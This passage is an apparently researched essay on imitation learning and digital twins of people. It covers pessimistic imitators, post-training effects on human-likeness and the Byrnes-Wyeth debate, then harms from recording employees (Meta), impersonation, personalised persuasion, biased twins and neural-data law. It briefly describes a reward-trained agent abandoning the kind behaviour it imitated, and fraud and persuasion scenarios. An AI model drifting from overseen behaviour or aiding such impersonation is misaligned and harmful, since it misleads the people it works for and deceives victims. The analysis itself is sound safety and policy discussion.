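Suppose three plausible models of the nurse assign probabilities of 2%, 0.5% and zero to falsifying the chart, and the rest to filling it in honestly. The pessimistic imitator assigns zero to falsification and 98% to honesty. With the remaining 2% probability, the system asks a human what to do. Because falsification has zero probability, no reward can make up for the penalty. The researchers summarise the change as replacing "Don't do anything I wouldn't do" with "Don't do anything I mightn't do".

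If the true description of the nurse is among the plausible models, this penalty is at least as strict as one measured against the nurse herself. Requests for help also become rarer. An earlier proof shows that the cubes of their probabilities add up to a finite number over unlimited time. For example, a probability of 1/√t at step t would meet this condition and give about 200 requests in the first 10,000 steps.

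Nobody can yet build this imitator, because keeping track of every plausible model takes far too much computation. Developers could approximate it by training several networks and using the lowest probability any of them assigns to each action, but Cohen and colleagues are reluctant to recommend that where a mistake could be catastrophic. Networks trained on similar data may all be wrong in the same cases. The method also rules out only what the person would never do, so an agent modelled on someone who lies occasionally could still lie often.

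### What post-training has done to language models

Language models offer a more direct test of what further training does, because developers release both pretrained and post-trained versions of some models. *Post-training makes large language models less human-like* (Binz, Akata and colleagues, 2026) compared such pairs on Psych-201, a successor to Psych-101 with about 26 million responses from 208,021 people. In almost every comparison, the pretrained model predicted people's choices better than its post-trained version did.

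On average, further training made models slightly worse at predicting people. The difference between the models before and after this training, divided by the spread of the scores, was 0.11 for models trained to follow instructions and 0.14 for models trained to reason. On this measure, 0.2 usually counts as small. But the loss has grown over time. For four successive generations of Qwen, a family of Chinese models, it was 0.02, 0.04, 0.13 and 0.16 after instruction training. The pretrained models got better at predicting people over the same period, so the growing loss seems to come from the training that followed.

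The researchers found that a model's top guess was right less often after post-training, so overconfidence can't fully explain the gap. Overconfidence would make the model underestimate how inconsistent people are, but it wouldn't change how often its top guess is right. The gap was widest in experiments on language and reasoning, and the researchers suggest that training for correct answers overwrites what the model had learned about human shortcuts and biases.

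*Alignment Makes Language Models Normative, Not Descriptive* (Shapira, Tennenholtz and Reichart, 2026) compared how well 120 pairs of pretrained and post-trained models predicted more than 10,000 human decisions. In games of several rounds, such as bargaining, the pretrained model predicted better in nearly ten comparisons for every one in which the post-trained model did. The post-trained models did better in one-off textbook games, choices between lotteries, and the first round of the longer games, before the players had any history with each other. Post-training seems to push a model towards what people ought to do in theory, which predicts behaviour well until people start reacting to how others have treated them, for example by retaliating when they feel cheated.

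The two studies' results partly conflict, since Binz and colleagues found some loss in every kind of experiment they examined. Both show a loss where people depart most from textbook predictions. Neither isolates the effect of reinforcement learning, because post-training usually includes other methods too.

Both also measure how well a model predicts people, rather than how the model itself behaves. A chatbot that no longer expects retaliation may have become less vengeful, or it may just misjudge people. Most users would welcome a less vengeful chatbot, even though it would be less human-like.

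Further training doesn't have to make a model less human-like. Centaur predicted people better than the model it started from, by 0.28 on the same scale, on tasks that weren't in its training data. Centaur was trained further on human choices, so the effect on human-likeness depends on what the training rewards.

### Learning after the records end

People keep learning throughout their lives, and an agent that couldn't would be badly suited to long projects. In 2025 Byrnes and Wyeth argued online about whether an agent that imitates people could keep learning and remain safe. Wyeth had proposed a plan for aligning advanced AI that relied on faithful imitations of people and on Cohen and Hutter's argument that such imitations would be safe.

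Byrnes objected, as he does in his later work, that an imitator can copy a person but not the way that person learns. If developers added a separate method of learning, the agent would be only partly an imitator, and the safety argument would no longer cover it. In his example, an agent that copies Pac-Man players who are kind to the ghosts soon stops being kind if developers then train it to raise its score.

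A KL penalty might not stop the agent from eating ghosts. If the players eat a ghost at 1% of their opportunities, and eating one is worth five times λ, the formula above implies that the agent will eat one at 60% of its opportunities.

Wyeth replied that he didn't want to add a separate objective. He argued that people learn, so a good enough imitation of a person should learn too, and in the same way. He accepted that current methods didn't imitate people faithfully enough, but he expected the obstacles to be much the same as those facing any developer building an AI that keeps learning. If nobody overcame them, he thought AI would be much less dangerous.

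Byrnes didn't think the two problems had to be solved together. If nobody had ever played Go, there would be no games to imitate, yet a program could still master it by playing itself. He proposed a test using AlphaZero, which learns chess this way. Researchers would stop its training at grandmaster level, a rating of about 2500, and train a network on the whole record of its improvement. They would then freeze that network and see whether it could continue the improvement to 3500. Both men thought today's methods would fail, but Wyeth thought a future imitator could succeed if it could play about as many games as AlphaZero does.

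Wyeth and Byrnes moved closer to agreement. Wyeth agreed that an imitator would need a powerful learning algorithm built in from the start. Imitation would then find the settings that match how a particular person learns, and Byrnes accepted that this could work in principle. Byrnes asked why Wyeth would need the rest of his plan, since a million fast copies of such a person could do safety research themselves. Wyeth answered that nobody has lived for a thousand years, so it isn't clear what a faithful imitation of someone thinking for that long would be.

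Byrnes expanded his argument in *You can't imitation-learn how to continual-learn* (2026). When a person or AlphaZero learns, the connections that store knowledge change, often over millions of steps. An imitator's parameters normally stay fixed after training, so it would have to reproduce all those changes in its temporary activity. He doubts that any practical network can do this for more than a small number of steps. He suggests testing this by training a language model on text with all linear algebra removed, then giving it a linear algebra textbook. He predicts that it couldn't build on the book, because each idea depends on others that it hasn't absorbed.

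Commenters pointed out that a model can write notes to itself. A clear note about what a matrix is could help it understand the next chapter, and reinforcement learning could train it to write better notes. Byrnes answered that the model starts reading its notes with no more understanding than it brought to the textbook, so the notes only give it more to read. This is the weakest part of his argument, because a good explanation can spare a reader many steps of thought, and nobody has shown how much a model could gain from explanations tailored to itself.

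The dispute may matter less if developers let models change their own parameters during use. *Are We in a Continual Learning Overhang?* argues that this may be closer than people commonly think, and warns that some safety research assumes fixed parameters. Human-likeness would then depend on what guides the changes.

If further training relies on imitation, as Wyeth wants, developers need records of people learning over years, preferably people who kept their values as they learned. The phone study by Shaikh and colleagues covered a single month. If further training relies on reward, developers can add a KL penalty, but it would penalise departures from the behaviour of a person who hasn't learned what the agent now knows. Much of what a well-informed agent ought to do would be improbable for that person. A strict penalty would block those actions, and a loose one would also allow harmful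 actions that are no less probable. Cohen and colleagues accept a similar limitation in their own solution, which they expect to allow only "decently-superhuman performance".

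## Harms to the people who are recorded or copied

Recording people and training a model on the data can harm them even if the model never acquires a goal of its own. Collecting the data can do harm before any model exists. Once the model is built, people who would misuse it may obtain it, and others may trust it more than they should. Some of these harms require a very accurate model.

### Recording employees at Meta

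In April 2026 Meta told its US staff that software on their work computers would record mouse movements, clicks, keystrokes and occasional screenshots. The company wanted to teach AI agents how people use computers, including basics such as drop-down menus and keyboard shortcuts. Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, told a staff meeting that AI models learn "from watching really smart people do things", according to WIRED's *Meta Exposed Data Internally From Its Controversial Employee-Tracking Program*. He thought his employees were, on average, significantly more intelligent than the contractors he could hire to produce such data.

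When one employee asked about opting out, Andrew Bosworth, Meta's chief technology officer, replied that there was "no option to opt out" on a work laptop, according to reporting by The Verge cited in Token Runner's *Teaching AI to Do Your Job* (2026). Meta promised not to use the data in performance reviews, according to Platformer's *The week that Meta employees became training data*. But staff worried that the software would capture passwords, immigration documents and credit card details, and some feared that they were training their own replacements. In the same week, Meta announced that it would cut about a tenth of its workforce. More than 1,800 employees eventually signed a petition against the programme.

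In June, Meta let staff pause the recording for up to 30 minutes at a time. It also said that it would summarise people's activities instead of recording their exact words, and that only a few engineers could see the raw data, according to heise's *After protests*. But according to an internal security notice on 22 June, anyone in the company could have opened 45,000 tables of employee data, including private conversations and performance records. Meta said it had no indication that any employee had accessed the data improperly, but it paused the programme that day, WIRED's *Meta Pauses Employee-Tracking Program Following Internal Data Leak* reports. The programme was still suspended in September, and Meta indicated that taking part would be optional if it returned.

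Accounts conflict on whether Meta trained any models on the recordings. Stan (2026), in *Meta pauses its employee mouse-tracking program over data-security fears*, writes that the software feeds them into Meta's models as training data. According to Business Standard's *Meta tried to turn employee activity into AI data. The plan backfired* (2026), Meta hasn't said whether it ever used them that way. Stan may only be describing what the programme was for.

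An employee whose private conversation was open to the whole company is harmed even if no one trains a model on it. Replacing employees requires a model that can do their work, but the model needn't resemble any one of them. A model trained on thousands of people's spreadsheets could do the accounts even if it were useless as a copy of any particular accountant.

An opt-out would have helped, though perhaps not much. An analysis published by RTÉ points out that the employer has more power, and an employee who fears losing her job may not dare to refuse. Her consent also can't cover the other people on her screen, since a screenshot of a chat shows both sides. Paid volunteers would be a fairer source. Token Runner cites a report that people who train AI typically earn $20 to $200 an hour, so a market for this work already exists.

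### Passing for somebody

A model of one person can be used to impersonate that person. A criminal with a finance director's old emails could train a model on them, then use it to impersonate the director and request an urgent payment from a junior colleague. Researchers have mostly tested digital twins on questionnaires and multiple-choice questions, rather than on whether they can fool the person's friends and colleagues, so it is hard to say how often this would work.

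How accurate the twin must be depends on how long the deception has to last. Suppose a colleague knows the director's style perfectly, and each message from the twin is slightly off, enough to multiply the odds that the sender is fake by 1.2. After three messages the odds have risen by a factor of only 1.7, but after fifty they have risen by about 9,000. A crude twin might therefore be good enough for a fraud that takes three messages, while one that had to replace a friend for months would need to be far better. Real colleagues notice less than this, and they may blame an odd message on a bad day. But a phone call to the real director would expose even a perfect twin of her emails.

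Keystroke recordings could allow another kind of impersonation. Some companies, such as TypingDNA, recognise people by how they type or move a mouse, as Biometric Update's *Meta tracks employee keystroke data for agentic AI model training* notes. A model might pass such a check, but only if it closely reproduced a particular person's typing rhythm. A model of how people type in general wouldn't be enough. Victims would find it much harder to change how they type than to change a stolen password.

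A copy can also do harm without deceiving anyone. A former employee may object if a company runs an openly labelled model of her that gives advice in her name. A less accurate copy is worse in this case, because people may blame her for its mistakes.

### Persuasion aimed at one person

A campaigner with a digital twin of a voter could test a hundred messages on it overnight and send the voter only the one that worked best. Experiments so far have mostly tested a simpler method, giving a language model a few facts about the person it is trying to persuade.

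The most quoted result comes from Salvi and colleagues (2025), who had people debate either another person or GPT-4. When GPT-4 had demographic information about its opponent, the odds of persuasion were 81.2% higher than with a human debater. If a human debater had an even chance of success, GPT-4's chance would be 64%. The figure combines the effect of having personal data with the effect of replacing a human debater with GPT-4. *Sensed but Not Told* (2026) correctly describes it as GPT-4 outperforming human debaters, while *Successive Training Stages and Large Language Model Persuasion* (2026) cites it as the gain over a persuader without personal data.

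*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) compared language models that had information about the person they were talking to, such as the person's initial opinion and reasons for it, with models that didn't. Across three experiments, 76,977 British adults discussed political issues with one of 19 models and rated their agreement with a statement on a 100-point scale before and after the conversation.

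| Change to the AI | Extra shift in opinion, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| Personal information | 0.43 |
| Ten times as much computing power in training | 1.59 |
| A prompt to rely on facts and evidence | 2.29 |
| Choosing replies with a model trained to predict persuasion (open models only) | 2.32 |

The 95% confidence interval for personal information was 0.22 to 0.64, so the effect is probably real but small. A plain instruction to be persuasive moved opinions by 8.3 points. One method in the experiments was close to rehearsing on a twin. The system generated at least twelve possible replies and picked the one that a second model, given the person's details, predicted would work best. No method of personalisation added more than one point.

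Caffier, Stavrova and Kleinberg measured donations instead of opinions in *Prosocial Persuasion at Scale?* (2026). They showed Americans six short charity appeals, some written by people and some by GPT-4.5, and let them give away any part of a ten-cent bonus. Some appeals were targeted to the reader's age, sex, politics and religiosity, some were generic, and some were targeted to the opposite sort of person. In the first experiment, with 658 people, the well-targeted appeals raised no more than the generic ones. In the second, with 642 people, they raised 13.7% of the bonus each, compared with 11.1%, a difference of about a quarter of a cent. The AI appeals were the same in both experiments, so the gain may come partly from the human writers, who wrote for people like themselves in the second.

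Other research suggests that personal information changes how people feel about an AI more readily than what they do. *Annie, Are You Okay?* (2026) cites a study in which matching a system's style to the user's personality improved the user's opinion of it without making it more persuasive. *Tailored to you* (2026) reviews another, in which access to earlier chats made users more likely to see the AI as a friend but had no effect on their social and emotional health. *Personalized to Persuade* (2026) gave 407 people advice in an unfamiliar fictional scenario. The cues that made the advice more or less persuasive had no detectable effect on how much people relied on it. People were also more likely to defer to an AI assistant than to an expert, even without personalisation.

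A rough formula shows what a better twin could add. Suppose that somebody's reactions to different messages vary by s points for reasons particular to that person, and that the twin's predictions of this variation have a correlation of r with the truth. If both follow a bell curve, choosing the best of 100 messages gains an average of

2.5 × r × s

If s is one point, a twin with a correlation of 0.2 gains half a point and a perfect twin gains 2.5 points. So a twin doesn't have to reach some minimum accuracy to be useful for persuasion. But if mostly the same arguments persuade everyone, s is small and even a perfect twin adds little, which may explain why the measured effects are modest.

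Mistakes can also work against the persuader. In Caffier and colleagues' first experiment, readers found AI appeals aimed at the wrong sort of person less persuasive than generic ones, by about a third of a standard deviation. In the second experiment, mistargeted appeals raised about as much as generic ones. But these appeals were wrong about nearly everything at once, and even a poor twin would rarely be that inaccurate.

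None of these experiments covers someone who exploits a private crisis. A swindler who learns from a leaked chat that a woman's son is travelling abroad can tell her that her son has been arrested and needs money. The swindler needs only that one fact, and no model of her personality.

### Twins that stand in for people

An organisation may consult twins because they are cheaper and quicker than people. An employer could interview twins of its applicants, or a government could ask a million twins about a new tax. The harm then comes from the twins' errors. Peng and colleagues found that these errors are larger for some groups, such as people with less education or lower incomes.

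Unequal accuracy can shut out a group even when the predictions are right on average. Suppose interview scores in two equally able groups of applicants follow a bell curve with an average of 50 and a standard deviation of 10, and an employer wants people who would score above 60. The twins' predictions have a correlation of 0.6 with real scores in the first group and 0.3 in the second, perhaps because people in the second group have written less online. When the data are less informative, a sensible prediction stays closer to the average. Out of 10,000 applicants in each group, about 1,590 would really score above 60, but the twins would predict such a score for about 480 people in the first group and 4 in the second.

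An employer who checked only whether the average prediction was fair would find nothing wrong. Lowering the pass mark would let in more people from the poorly modelled group, but they would still be underrepresented, and the employer would have to interview the applicants to fix that.

Research and policy often need only totals, in which errors about individuals can cancel out, but errors that all the twins share remain. A survey of 1,000 real people has a margin of error of about 3 percentage points. Surveying a million twins would reduce this to 0.1, but the result could still be wrong by 30 points. A health department that trusted the twins in Zhang and Ma's vaccine scenario would expect at least 90% of people to accept, when only about 55% would. Peng and colleagues' twins also objected less than real people to algorithms in hiring, so a company that asked twins whether applicants would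 mind being judged by twins would probably get too favourable an answer.

This harm requires a twin that is wrong about some people but right often enough for an organisation to keep using it. An organisation might keep a twin that is right four times out of five, for example, and the applicants it misjudges may never learn why they were rejected.

### What a brain recording could give away

People have some control over what their behaviour reveals, since they can delete an angry email or keep quiet about an illness, but they have much less control over their brain's responses. An EEG recording can show signs of epilepsy that the wearer doesn't know about, and the brain responds differently to something familiar even if the person says nothing.

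In *On the Feasibility of Side-Channel Attacks with Brain-Computer Interfaces*, Martinovic and colleagues (2012) used that response to guess private information, such as part of a PIN. They showed pictures of things such as digits, banks and faces to people wearing a cheap EEG headset. The signals reduced the uncertainty by about 15% to 40% compared with random guessing. For a digit from 0 to 9, a 30% reduction is about one bit, which is equivalent to narrowing ten equally likely options to five. That wouldn't reveal the digit, but it could help a thief guess it.

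Disclosure can therefore do harm even when accuracy is low. A test that sounds accurate can also do harm through false accusations. Suppose an employer scans 1,000 staff for signs of deceit, 10 of them are deceiving it, and the test is right 80% of the time for both deceivers and honest people. It will flag 8 of the deceivers and 198 honest people. Detecting a complicated motive such as malice would need much better data than anyone has, but an employer that believed in the test could do harm long before such data existed.

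Bodily signals could also help a persuader. *Sensed but Not Told* reports that a language model's persuasion changes when it adapts to people's physiological signals without telling them. People who don't know about the adaptation can't choose to avoid it by taking off the sensor.

### What the law protects

Several US states have added neural data to their privacy laws since 2024. These laws mostly regulate how companies collect and use the data, and training an AI model is one of many uses.

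| State | Main protection for neural data | How far it covers training |
|---|---|---|
| Colorado | Companies need consent to process it | Only if they use the data, or intend to, for identifying people |
| California | People can tell a business to limit its use | Only if the business uses the data to infer things about them |
| Montana | Companies need consent to collect and use it | Uses beyond the product's main purpose need separate consent |
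| Connecticut | Companies need consent to process it | Privacy notices must also disclose any use of personal data to train large language models |

Montana's rule comes closest to giving people control over training. A company that sold someone a headset for meditation would need that person's separate consent before using the recordings to train an unrelated model. In Colorado, a company that trained a general model without trying to identify anyone could argue that the protection for neural data didn't apply. California's definition of neural data leaves out information inferred from non-neural data, so it probably wouldn't cover the brain responses that a model such as TRIBE v2 predicts from the video somebody watched, even if the predictions were accurate.

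These laws offer little help to employees. Colorado's and Connecticut's privacy laws don't cover people acting as employees. California's does, and it counts keystroke patterns as biometric information if they can identify somebody. It lets staff see, and in many cases delete, what their employer has collected, but it doesn't give them a general right to refuse the recording.

Chile went further in 2021, when it amended its constitution to require that the law protect brain activity and information drawn from it. In 2023 its Supreme Court heard a complaint by Guido Girardi, a former senator who had bought an EEG headset from the American company Emotiv. Emotiv had kept his brain data and argued that it could use them for research once they were anonymised. The court ordered the company to delete the data and held that such research needed his specific consent. A company that trained a model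 on anonymised recordings would face much the same objection, though the case didn't concern AI training.

UNESCO, the United Nations' cultural and scientific agency, adopted a recommendation on the ethics of neurotechnology in November 2025. It calls for explicit consent and warns against using neurotechnology to monitor employees' productivity or build profiles of them. It also covers other bodily data that can reveal mental states, such as eye movements. Its principle of consent would extend to training AI on such data, but the recommendation isn't binding, so it protects people only where governments turn it into law.

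Even a strong right to deletion may come too late, because erasing a recording doesn't undo the changes it made to a model's parameters. Retraining a large model without one person's data is expensive. Since 2025, California's privacy law has covered personal information that an AI system can output, which addresses part of this problem. That could help someone whose private messages a model can repeat, but it is less clear that it would help an employee whose recordings only made an agent slightly better at using drop-down menus.
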